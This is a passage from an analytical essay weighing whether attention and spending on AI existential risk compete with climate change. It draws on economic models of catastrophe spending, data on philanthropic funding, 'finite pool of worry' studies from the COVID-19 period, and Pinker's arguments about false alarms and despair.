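Leaving one threat alone makes the others more worth preventing, whereas paying to avert it makes them less so. Martin and Pindyck consider a disaster that is certain to halve consumption at some future date. With η at 2, society would give up 33 per cent of consumption to prevent it. If a second disaster of the same size were also coming, society would give up 40 per cent to prevent the first, because another loss hurts people more if they are going to be poor anyway.

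This is the reverse of what happens with two risks of extinction, where leaving one untreated lowers the value of dealing with the other because humanity can go extinct only once. A second economic disaster would hurt the survivors of the first. Climate change would mostly leave survivors, so if governments did nothing about it, they would have more reason to guard against any AI disaster that would make the same people poorer still.

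The 2015 model treats disasters as losses of consumption, but some would kill people. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, a later working paper by the same two economists, explains that this matters so much because a fall in consumption takes a little from everyone, while death takes everything from some. By the 2015 paper's calculation, if a life is worth six times what a person consumes in a lifetime, avoiding a 1% chance of death, for example, is worth at least as much as avoiding a 5% fall in consumption.

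In the published version of *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2021) found that avoiding major pandemics would be worth giving up 10 per cent or more of annual consumption, and that the risk of pandemics considerably raises what people should pay to guard against economic disasters. So a deadly threat can strengthen the case for dealing with one that does only economic damage. But if society did pay 10 per cent of consumption to prevent pandemics, it would be spending so much that further large programmes would need a stronger justification.

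None of this can be applied directly to human extinction. When η is above 1, welfare in the 2015 model falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so preventing total ruin would be worth almost any price. Martin and Pindyck therefore have to assume that catastrophes are not too extreme. Valuing the prevention of extinction requires putting a finite value on people's lives.

### How much to spend on AI risk

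In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values reducing AI risk using the figure that American agencies use when they decide on safety rules, about $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. He takes the comparison to show that people accept large costs to avoid dying, without claiming that this was the right amount.

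In his model, a single risk of extinction arrives after ten years, and people decide how much to spend on reducing it in the meantime. His baseline assumes that:

- AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone if nobody spends anything on prevention
- spending could remove at most half of that risk
- spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- future generations count for nothing

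On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years. If the risk is 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the figure falls to 8.3 per cent. If only a fifth of the risk can be removed, it falls to 5.9 per cent. If future people are given some weight, equal to that of just one more generation the size of today's population, it rises to 29.5 per cent.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in about 65 per cent of the runs and zero in a third of them.

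Those zeros are the most useful part of the paper for anyone deciding between AI and the climate, because they show when a sceptic would be right. In Jones's model the first dollar has a limited value, unlike under logarithmic returns, so it may not be worth spending. His rough test is to multiply three things: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives at stake from the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, people should spend nothing. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It would be 0.6 if only a tenth of the risk were removable, and 0.3 if the risk were 0.1 per cent.

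A sceptic can therefore justify spending nothing on AI risk without believing that AI is perfectly safe. They need only think that the risk is ten times smaller than in Jones's baseline, or that spending is five times less effective at reducing it. The size of the risk is a separate dispute, but the effectiveness of spending is at least as uncertain. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of AI safety research reduces the chance of extinction, so Jones had to choose a range. Someone who chose a more pessimistic range would find that the best amount to spend is zero more than a third of the time.

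Jones's large answers are also open to Martin and Pindyck's objection, since he considers AI almost by itself. Other existential risks enter his model only by making the future less certain, and he expects that to matter little as long as they are small, for the same reason that a p1 of 0.01 matters little. But a programme costing 15.8 per cent of GDP would leave people noticeably poorer. In his model, the value of a dollar declines as in the worked example above, with an η of 2, so giving up each further dollar would then hurt about 41 per cent more. Spending on that scale would crowd out work on the climate. At 1 per cent of GDP, giving up each further dollar would hurt only about 2 per cent more.

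Jones now recommends spending at least that 1 per cent. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Stanford's business school, puts this at more than $310 billion a year for the United States and quotes Jones as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is about 170 times what AI safety funders expect to grant in 2026. These funders already find it hard to place the money they have, so the field could not spend $310 billion well next year, though governments might spend some of it on inspectors or protection against pandemics. The model is stronger evidence for increasing spending than for any particular total.

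Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any concern for the distant future, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think governments should avoid the argument from future generations because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which democracies cannot demand. Their conclusion covers several catastrophes, so it does not support the idea that a government must choose one.

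### Where the money would go otherwise

All these calculations assume that somebody can move money from one problem to the other. Alexander thought this was mostly untrue of AI safety. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* he predicted that if the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk stopped paying for AI research, neither would give the money to Acemoglu's causes. The fund would switch to nuclear war, pandemics or some other existential risk, and Musk, he joked, would spend the money on a giant tunnel through the moon.

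The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, fits the prediction well. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86 per cent of its 2025 money went to AI and about 7 per cent to its second-largest area, biosecurity, which also deals with threats that might kill everyone.

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, fits this pattern less well. AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes it supports, and on 23 July 2026 it announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives in poor countries. Coefficient Giving could easily have spent its AI money on malaria nets, so people who complain that effective altruism has drifted from malaria to AI are describing a choice that this donor does face.

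So far Coefficient Giving has increased funding for both GiveWell and AI safety. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that the gift replaced an earlier commitment of $175 million for the year, and the bulletin forecasts that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants will rise from $400 million to $1 billion. These increases do not rule out a trade-off, because GiveWell might have received even more if AI had received less. Both organisations have also lowered their standards as the money arrived. GiveWell used to look for grants at least eight times as good as its benchmark and now accepts six. Because returns fall as funding grows, each cause loses less when additional money goes to the other.

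Alexander's claim has also become dated since 2021 because new funders have appeared. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and the bulletin expects it to give $250 million in 2026. Its interests include the safety of AI models and AI's effects on the economy and young people. A critic who cares about jobs or children could reasonably hope to get some of that money.

Climate campaigners have less to hope for, because the other interests that the bulletin mentions include animal welfare, biosecurity and the life sciences but not the climate, although a few of its descriptions are too general to rule it out. There is also little sign of money moving from climate to AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing fame had not yet brought in much money from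 new funders. That was before Coxon's resignation in September. Foundations gave $6 billion towards limiting climate change in 2024, 30 per cent more than the year before and over twice as much as in 2020, according to ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*. The Packard Foundation's *In conversation* reports early signs that climate giving held steady or rose again in 2025.

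Two totals can rise together even if growth in one slows growth in the other, so a sudden new appeal for money, unrelated to existing charities, would be a better test. The economists Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx studied donations after deadly tornadoes in the United States. They found that people living well outside a tornado's path gave more to charity afterwards, and saw no sign that other charities lost out. This counts against the idea that donors have a fixed sum to give away. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, where a few very rich people supply most of the money and may well have decided in advance how much to give each year.

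Governments and investors supply most climate finance, and AI safety grants do not seem to be holding them back. Growth in climate finance slowed to about 2.5 per cent in 2025. Abraham and colleagues blame much of the slowdown on a fall in Chinese investment while China was changing how it prices renewable power. In 2024, aid from richer governments fell because of tight budgets and high interest rates. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the world needs to invest at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, about $4.1 trillion more than it does now. If every AI safety funder gave its whole 2026 budget to the climate instead, that would close about 0.04 per cent of the gap.

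## Does worry about one threat reduce worry about another?

Pinker's argument depends on a limit to how much people can worry, but he offered no separate evidence for one. Psychologists have proposed such a limit in the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others.

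### Weber's farmers

The idea comes from the psychologist Elke Weber, who first used it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (Weber, 2010) describes an experiment with farmers in Argentina. The farmers worked through two scenarios in which they chose crops and decided how to grow them. In each scenario they rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about the political situation, the weather and climate, the cost of their supplies, and the price of crops at harvest. The only difference in the second scenario was a forecast of bad growing weather. The farmers' worry about the climate went up, and their worry about politics went down even though nothing about Argentine politics had changed.

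This is what the hypothesis predicts, but the way the farmers gave their ratings could also explain it. They rated the same four worries twice in one exercise. A farmer who has just given the weather a 9 might lower the rating for politics to show which matters more this season, without worrying any less about politics.

Weber also points to polls. The share of Americans who called climate change a "very serious" problem held at 47 per cent from 2006 to April 2008, then fell to 35 per cent by October 2009, after the financial crisis. These polls can't separate the effect of the crisis from that of other events in those eighteen months, and Weber notes in the same article that Americans' beliefs about the climate were increasingly dividing along party lines.

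In a talk covered in Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber explained an earlier dip after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by saying that "We only have so much attention and worry to go around". But attention and worry differ. A father who spends the day in hospital with one child will hardly think about the other child's exam, but if you ask him about it, he may be as worried as ever. The separate "finite pool of attention" hypothesis is that attending more to one threat means attending less to others, whatever happens to worry.

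Weber drew a different lesson from the finite pool of worry than Pinker would. She urged caution about frightening people over the climate, because that might lower their concern about other risks. If the supply of worry were fixed, this would apply to every cause. Stokes's warnings about heatwaves would make people less afraid of AI, and Pinker's two unmistakable threats, climate change and nuclear war, would compete with each other.

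### COVID-19 as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good test of the finite pool of worry hypothesis. It frightened almost everyone within a few weeks in early 2020, and researchers could see how it affected worry about climate change. If a disease that closed schools and killed people's relatives did not crowd out worry about the climate, articles about AI are unlikely to.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, before the pandemic, and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change in four ways. Three ratings did not change significantly, and the fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. On four of five questions about whether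 climate change is real and caused by people, respondents became very slightly more convinced.

Survey respondents also judged whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom, 43 per cent chose COVID-19 and 42 per cent chose climate change. For the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19. They answered while still living under lockdown.

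Other events between the two surveys, including Australian wildfires and mass protests by young climate strikers, might have raised worry about the climate by about as much as the virus lowered it. Evensen and colleagues checked whether people who had heard about such events changed their views more than people who had not, and found no sign that they did. A more serious limit is that the surveys measured judgements about climate change more than feelings, and people can worry less about climate change while still believing it is serious.

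Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, compared how worried 7,998 people in Norway said they were about climate change in January 2020, before the virus reached the country, with how worried the same people said they were a year later. Their worry had fallen by a small but statistically significant amount. The average among all respondents in each year, including those who answered only once, fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

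This fall looks like support for Weber's hypothesis. But if fear of the virus had used up people's worry, those who feared it most should have had the largest drop in worry about the climate. Gregersen and colleagues found no such relationship in a subsample of 2,065 people who had also rated their worry about catching the virus or having a relative catch it. The fall was also concentrated among people born before 1980. Younger people's worry about the climate did not change significantly, although they were no less worried about the virus than most.

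An effect would be easy to miss in Norway, because few people died there and people were not very afraid of infection. Gregersen and colleagues also did not ask about worry over jobs or money, which might have reduced worry about climate change even though fear of infection did not.

Weber herself helped run the broadest test. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys with tweets and news articles from the United States, Italy and China. A poster with early results, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 articles. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. According to the poster, when a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, that person's worry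 about climate change tended to rise too. So did worry about terrorism, which has very little to do with a virus.

Sisco and colleagues conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention but "limited evidence" for a finite pool of worry. The conclusion carries extra weight because Weber, one of the co-authors, had more reason than most people to hope for a different one.

Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, used another British panel and reached the opposite conclusion. He compared answers from November 2019 and June 2020, the latter being the same month as the second British survey by Evensen and colleagues. The share of people who named climate change as the most important issue fell by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 gives the environment full priority over economic growth, the average answer moved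 about a quarter of a point towards growth.

Both British findings can be correct, because Evensen and colleagues asked for ratings and Beiser-McGrath asked people to choose. Only one issue can be the most important, so a new crisis will push older ones down the list even if nobody worries about them any less. Beiser-McGrath's explanation is also economic. He found strong effects on the choice between growth and the environment among people who had felt able to pay their bills before the pandemic and then became afraid that they could not. Their change of priorities is understandable without assuming a limit on worry.

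### Why tweets and surveys disagree

*Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020, and found that sharing of climate links fell by 80 per cent as Covid-19 spread in spring 2020.

Evensen and colleagues found something similar in about 124 million British tweets. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 per cent of them in the year before March 2020 and in 0.064 per cent over the following months, when "covid" appeared in about 1.5 per cent. The share of tweets mentioning climate fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point, about a twentieth of what COVID-19 gained, so nearly all the attention that went to the virus came from other subjects.

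But climate change, which received little attention to begin with, lost more than half of it, while all other subjects together lost under 2 per cent of theirs. So a new crisis does not take the same proportion of attention from every subject, even though sport and fashion get far more attention than any serious cause. Counting single words is a crude method, and lockdowns also stopped marches and postponed that year's United Nations climate summit, which left less climate news to talk about. Warnings about AI don't disrupt climate events in this way, so they would probably divert less attention than the pandemic did.

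Researchers mostly agree that attention to climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they disagree about whether worry fell too. The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh think it did. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022), they analysed nearly 19 million tweets, according to Stony Brook University's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). Tweets about climate change fell from 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to TBR News Media's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says*. They fell even though Twitter had more daily users and, in 2021, traditional media covered climate change more.

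Smirnov and Hsieh also looked at the tone of the tweets. When COVID-19 cases and deaths went up, people tweeted about climate change less often and with less fear and anger. If people's attention were limited but their worry were not, one might expect them to tweet less often but with as much fear and anger as before.

*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) later found the same pattern in more data. It covers nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022 and uses three word lists to measure emotion. Expressions of fear and anxiety about the climate fell when COVID-19 surged, even after allowing for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 American election. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, as one might expect if the virus had become less frightening.

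These are careful studies of tweets, but the average tweet can change without any person changing. Suppose in January a thousand frightened members of the public and a hundred climate scientists are tweeting about the climate. In April most of the public tweet about the virus instead, while the scientists carry on. The average climate tweet is now much calmer, although nobody has become calmer about the climate. As The Psychologist remarks, people can be concerned about something without tweeting about it. The surveys by Evensen and Gregersen avoid this problem because the same people answered them twice.

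Surveys also have a weakness, because asking about a threat reminds people of it. In experiments by the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues, directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth dealing with (CU Boulder, 2020). A survey therefore measures how worried people are after being reminded of a threat. Tweets are a better guide to what people think about unprompted.

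It matters in practice both whether people worry about climate change when reminded of it and whether they think of it without a reminder. A voter who reads a party's climate policy before an election is reminded of the problem, and the surveys suggest that she will still be worried about it. A couple replacing their boiler during a pandemic may have no such reminder and may not think about the climate at all.

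Van Boven's result also suggests that people who pay less attention to a threat for a long time could gradually come to worry less about it. The small fall in worry in Norway after a year would fit that. But if the pandemic did reduce worry about climate change, the effect did not last. Gregersen and colleagues also cite surveys from the second half of 2021 in which that worry reached a record high in several countries, including Norway.

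### When worry spreads

Some psychologists expect worry about one threat to spread to others, especially related ones, as when somebody who has just been burgled starts checking the smoke alarm. In *Lost in between crises*, Ekinci and Van Lange treat this hypothesis, called affect generalisation, and the finite pool as rival accounts of how COVID-19 might affect people's response to other crises. Fear of the virus should lower fear of climate change if worry is a finite pool, and raise it if worry spreads.

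Two large European surveys support the idea that worry about one threat spreads to another. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) found that fear of COVID-19 reinforced concern about the climate. But anxious people tend to worry about many things, so a survey that only compares people with one another will tend to find that those who fear the virus also fear climate change, even if neither fear causes the other. The early result from Sisco and colleagues is more persuasive because they followed changes within the same person.

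A European survey of about 27,000 people finished one round in January 2022, the month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and ran another that autumn. According to *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, fear of climate change rose between the two rounds in 19 of the European Union's 27 member states. The rise may be due to the summer in between, one of the hottest recorded in Europe, rather than to the war, but the war clearly left most Europeans able to fear climate change as well.

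Other findings suggest that worry about one threat can reduce worry about another. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites evidence that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed. Gregersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which greater anxiety about a nuclear accident was associated with less anxiety about global warming and chemicals in food.

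Whether one worry reduces another may depend on the pair. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* applies an ecological model of competing species to surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. The model treats each concern like a population whose growth can help or hinder the growth of another. More concern about the environment often helped concern about the economy to grow, while some other pairs of concerns competed.

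Pinker's argument depends on worry about AI lowering worry about climate change and nuclear war in particular. Someone who thinks the total amount of worry is strictly fixed could still say that when two worries rise together, a third must have fallen, and no survey can rule that out, because no survey asks about everything. But this wouldn't support Pinker's argument, because the worry that fell could be an unrelated one, such as fear of flying.

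### Headlines about extinction

Only one large set of experiments directly tests warnings about AI, and it measures their effect on concern about the harm AI does now. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction by AI lowers that concern. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

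In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards. They randomly assigned people to groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

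The participants then rated several possible effects of AI. In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question could mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately in the second experiment, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May. Those participants rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans in June, used all three questions.

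The warnings of catastrophe did what one would expect to people's views about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of present harms:

| Rating of AI's present harms | Scale | Effect of headlines about catastrophe | Adjusted P-value |
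|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, first experiment | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, third experiment | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, third experiment | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, second experiment | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, third experiment | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, second experiment | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, third experiment | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

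A P-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi raised their P-values because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, and some would have fallen below 0.05 by chance. Six of the seven effects are positive, which is the direction affect generalisation predicts, but only the one from the first experiment is clearly more than chance.

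The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in how significant people thought the impact of present harms would be. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, and this one only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose figures imply that any fall among its participants was probably no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. However, the third experiment did not repeat the second exactly, because it included no Britons and its participants rated every statement instead of just one. A small distracting effect on this one measure therefore remains possible.

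People in the third experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Narayanan, who had argued in 2023 that avoiding extinction was not an urgent priority, responded to the study by saying publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He and Kapoor later objected to the press coverage of Coxon, but the experiments don't address that objection because they don't test what the press chooses to cover.

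Each participant saw only five headlines, once, whereas someone who follows AI news may see hundreds in a year. Participants then reported what they thought, so the results on distraction do not show what they would go on to do. Hoes and Gilardi also measured how important people considered other societal issues, which is closer to Stokes's concern about the climate, but the main text of their article gives no result for that question.

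Another version of the distraction argument is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but don't settle what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

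Narayanan thinks this has not happened either. In his view, people concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with catastrophe have benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together. His judgement carries some weight because it goes against his earlier position, but it is an observation about one country's politics, not a measurement.

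To show that talk of extinction diverts institutions, critics also have to separate its effects from those of the technology. People often say that such talk feeds hype and investment, which then crowd out attention to present harm. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the interest and investment, which then made people worry about where AI was heading. They accept that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. But it isn't clear that executives need talk of extinction to do that.

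### AI against the climate

There is little evidence on AI and climate specifically, and much of it is indirect. Polls suggest that AI has not displaced the public's other priorities. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that most people favour strong regulation of AI but rank it low compared with other issues.

In the Gallup polls that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, AI can have taken at most about half a percentage point of first choices from climate change. That figure assumes that everyone who named AI or advancing technology would otherwise have named climate change, which is very unlikely. The true figure is probably much smaller, because some of them would have named the economy, immigration or something else. Beiser-McGrath found a loss of roughly half a percentage point in Britain after a pandemic and a severe economic shock.

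The limit doesn't apply to attention. Someone may spend an evening reading about Coxon's resignation and still tell a pollster that the most important problem is the cost of living. Stokes complained about attention, and she may well be right that AI took a great deal of it in September 2026. But to show that climate change lost attention as a result, one would have to compare climate coverage before and after the resignation and account for other news. Counting stories about AI would not be enough, because they might have replaced stories about other subjects, such as celebrities.

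It has also become harder to study this question as researchers did with COVID-19. Jiménez reported in Scientific American that academics could once apply for free access to Twitter's archives. After Twitter became X, one research team would have had to pay at least $42,000 a month for as many tweets as it had analysed.

A cheaper test would be an experiment in which researchers show people the headlines Hoes and Gilardi used, ask how worried they are about climate change, and ask again a month later. If the pandemic is a guide, worry about the climate would stay about the same or rise slightly. But COVID-19 was an immediate threat, whereas AI and climate change both require people to think about the future, so worries about those two might compete more directly than worries about the virus and the climate did.

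### What runs out, and for whom

For individuals, the scarce resource is attention. Weber points out that people can save or borrow money but can't save up attention. Still, they have new attention to give each day, and events can quickly draw it back to an old problem. Spisak and colleagues found that interest in climate change on Facebook recovered for a while in the autumn of 2020, when record wildfires and droughts hit the United States, even though the pandemic was far from over.

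Newspapers have a stricter limit, because a front page has room for only one main story. In the poster by Sisco and colleagues, greater coverage of COVID-19 went with less coverage of climate change and terrorism, which were substitutes in Alexander's terms. It also went with more coverage of unemployment and the economy, which were complements because the pandemic was making both worse.

Coverage of AI could work in the same way. A week of stories about human extinction from AI might leave less room for a report on melting glaciers but more for one on the electricity data centres use, which is partly a climate story. A climate campaigner might do better to offer editors the data-centre report than to ask them to drop AI.

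Parliaments have limited time too, and there the order of priorities matters more than the amount of worry. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* notes that an issue's importance in policymaking is linked to where the public ranks it. In 2010, Weber observed that the Obama administration had ranked climate legislation near the bottom of its priorities, about where voters ranked it, although three quarters of Americans had told pollsters in 2006 that global warming was a serious problem.

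Pinker could therefore make a better argument by leaving out anxiety and saying that AI competes with climate change for front pages and time in parliament. That would justify telling editors and party managers to ration their time, but it would give an ordinary reader who fears both AI and climate change no reason to stop fearing either.

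## Do warnings of catastrophe cause fatalism and costly mistakes?

Pinker would object to warnings about AI even if people could worry about everything at once. He thinks warnings of catastrophe can also frighten governments into disastrous decisions and persuade ordinary people that nothing is worth doing.

The harm from a false alarm can grow with the size of the supposed danger. A minister who wrongly fears a salt shortage will buy too much salt, but one who wrongly fears the country's destruction may accept almost any harm to prevent it, including a war, and may act without proof for fear that proof would come too late. Pinker quotes President George W. Bush's warning before the invasion of Iraq that the "smoking gun" might turn out to be a "mushroom cloud". Similarly, a government that wrongly believed a rival's superintelligence would kill everyone might bomb the rival's data centres,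 causing a catastrophe when there would otherwise have been none.

Despair works in the opposite direction, because giving up fossil fuels requires sacrifices now for the sake of the future, and people have little reason to make them if they think there won't be one. Fear can also hurt people directly. Pinker cites Elin Kelsey, an environmental communicator, who says that film ratings protect children from sex and violence, but nobody objects when a scientist tells a second-grade class that the planet is ruined. Frightening children this way would harm them even if they all grew up to be campaigners.

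### False alarms

All of Pinker's examples of harmful alarms involve nuclear weapons. He says that fear of a "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles, set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. Fear that Saddam Hussein was developing a nuclear bomb served to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. And the great powers refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly because they want to be able to use them against threats such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

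The missile gap and Iraq are good evidence that a false alarm can do far more harm than prompting a few unnecessary precautions. In both cases the warning was about a particular enemy, which made building more missiles or attacking first look like self-defence. Freitas-Groff argues that stirring up fear of one nuclear power may lead to an arms race, whereas talking about gradual disarmament should not, and he asks why people cannot make the same distinction when they talk about AI. He also points out that Pinker considers nuclear weapons a serious problem and presumably wouldn't want people to stop discussing them. This is a strong reply, because if the examples showed that warnings are too dangerous to give, they would count most directly against Pinker's own warnings about nuclear war.

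The refusal to rule out first use is a different kind of case. Pinker now takes bioterrorism and cyberattacks seriously himself. If they are real dangers, nobody was wrong to warn about them, and the mistake was to keep open the option of responding with nuclear weapons.

Pinker could reply that warnings and responses are hard to separate, because frightened governments often reach for weapons. Someone who shouts that there is a gunman in a crowded shop is partly to blame for the crush at the door. The race between OpenAI and Anthropic may already be an example in AI, since both companies grew out of worry about the technology. The effect of a warning depends largely on its content. People who hear that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world have a reason to hurry, while people who hear that nobody will be able to control it, no matter who builds it, have a reason to stop.

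Judging whether warnings do more harm than good also requires counting those that helped and those that people wrongly ignored. Pinker himself lists the ozone hole and atmospheric nuclear tests among the problems the world has dealt with, and governments acted on both after scientists raised the alarm. Torres adds the warnings about Nazi Germany in the 1930s, which governments took seriously too late. Nobody has made a complete count, and both sides can cite examples.

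### The millennium bug

Pinker's example of a technological false alarm is Y2K. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they would act as if it were 1900. People predicted that planes would fall from the sky and nuclear power plants would melt down. Companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker was in New Zealand, the first country to reach the new year, and nothing happened. He compares the people who took credit for this to a salesman who cites the absence of elephants as proof that his elephant repellent works.

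The elephant comparison is fair only if there would have been no problems without the preparations. Pinker's evidence is that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. That is the right kind of evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because those who did nothing may have had fewer old mainframes or may have used software that its makers had already repaired for everyone.

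Later reviews gave the repairs more credit. The US Senate's final report on Y2K found that government and industry had averted a crisis, although they may have overspent by about 30 per cent. A Retro Report documentary, which The New York Times published with a short article, concluded that much of the alarm was overblown and that most embedded chips had not needed fixing, but that some concerns were legitimate. It also credited lessons from the Y2K work with helping financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Torres notes that Pinker's book cites the article but omits these conclusions. Officials had an interest in finding the money well spent, so it remains uncertain how much the repairs prevented.

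Even if Pinker is right about Y2K, it's a poor example of the harms he fears. Wasting $100 billion would be a serious mistake, but the frightening predictions didn't start a war or make programmers give up. It probably helped that programmers had a fixed deadline and knew how to make the repairs. People who worry about superintelligence have no agreed date for its arrival and no proven remedy, so their fear could more easily turn into hopelessness.

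### Despair and the 2013 survey

Pinker's main evidence for despair is a 2013 survey. He reports that most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim and so we have to "focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) gives a full account of the survey, which covered 2,073 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Of these, 54 per cent put the chance of our way of life ending within 100 years at 50 per cent or more, and 24 per cent said the same about humans being wiped out. Everyone then said how far they agreed with six statements. The table shows the percentage who agreed, grouped by how likely they thought each outcome was.

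| Statement | End of our way of life: under 50% | End of our way of life: 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future is grim, so look after ourselves and those we love | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |
| We need to return to traditional religious teachings | 31 | 39 | 31 | 47 |
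| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

Pinker's majority is the 52 per cent in the first row. He does not mention that 79 per cent of the same people agreed that we need to transform our way of life to create a better future. Respondents could agree with more than one statement, so at least 31 per cent of this group agreed with both. The two are compatible, since a mother can store food for her family and also join a campaign. The second statement is the closest to Pinker's "Eat, drink and be merry", and people who expected our way of life to end were slightly less likely than others to agree with it.

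The figures on extinction, which Pinker doesn't cite, support him better. People who thought extinction was at least 50 per cent likely were more inclined than others to look after their own (60 per cent compared with 44 per cent) and to enjoy life and not worry. But they were about as likely as everyone else to say we need to transform our way of life.

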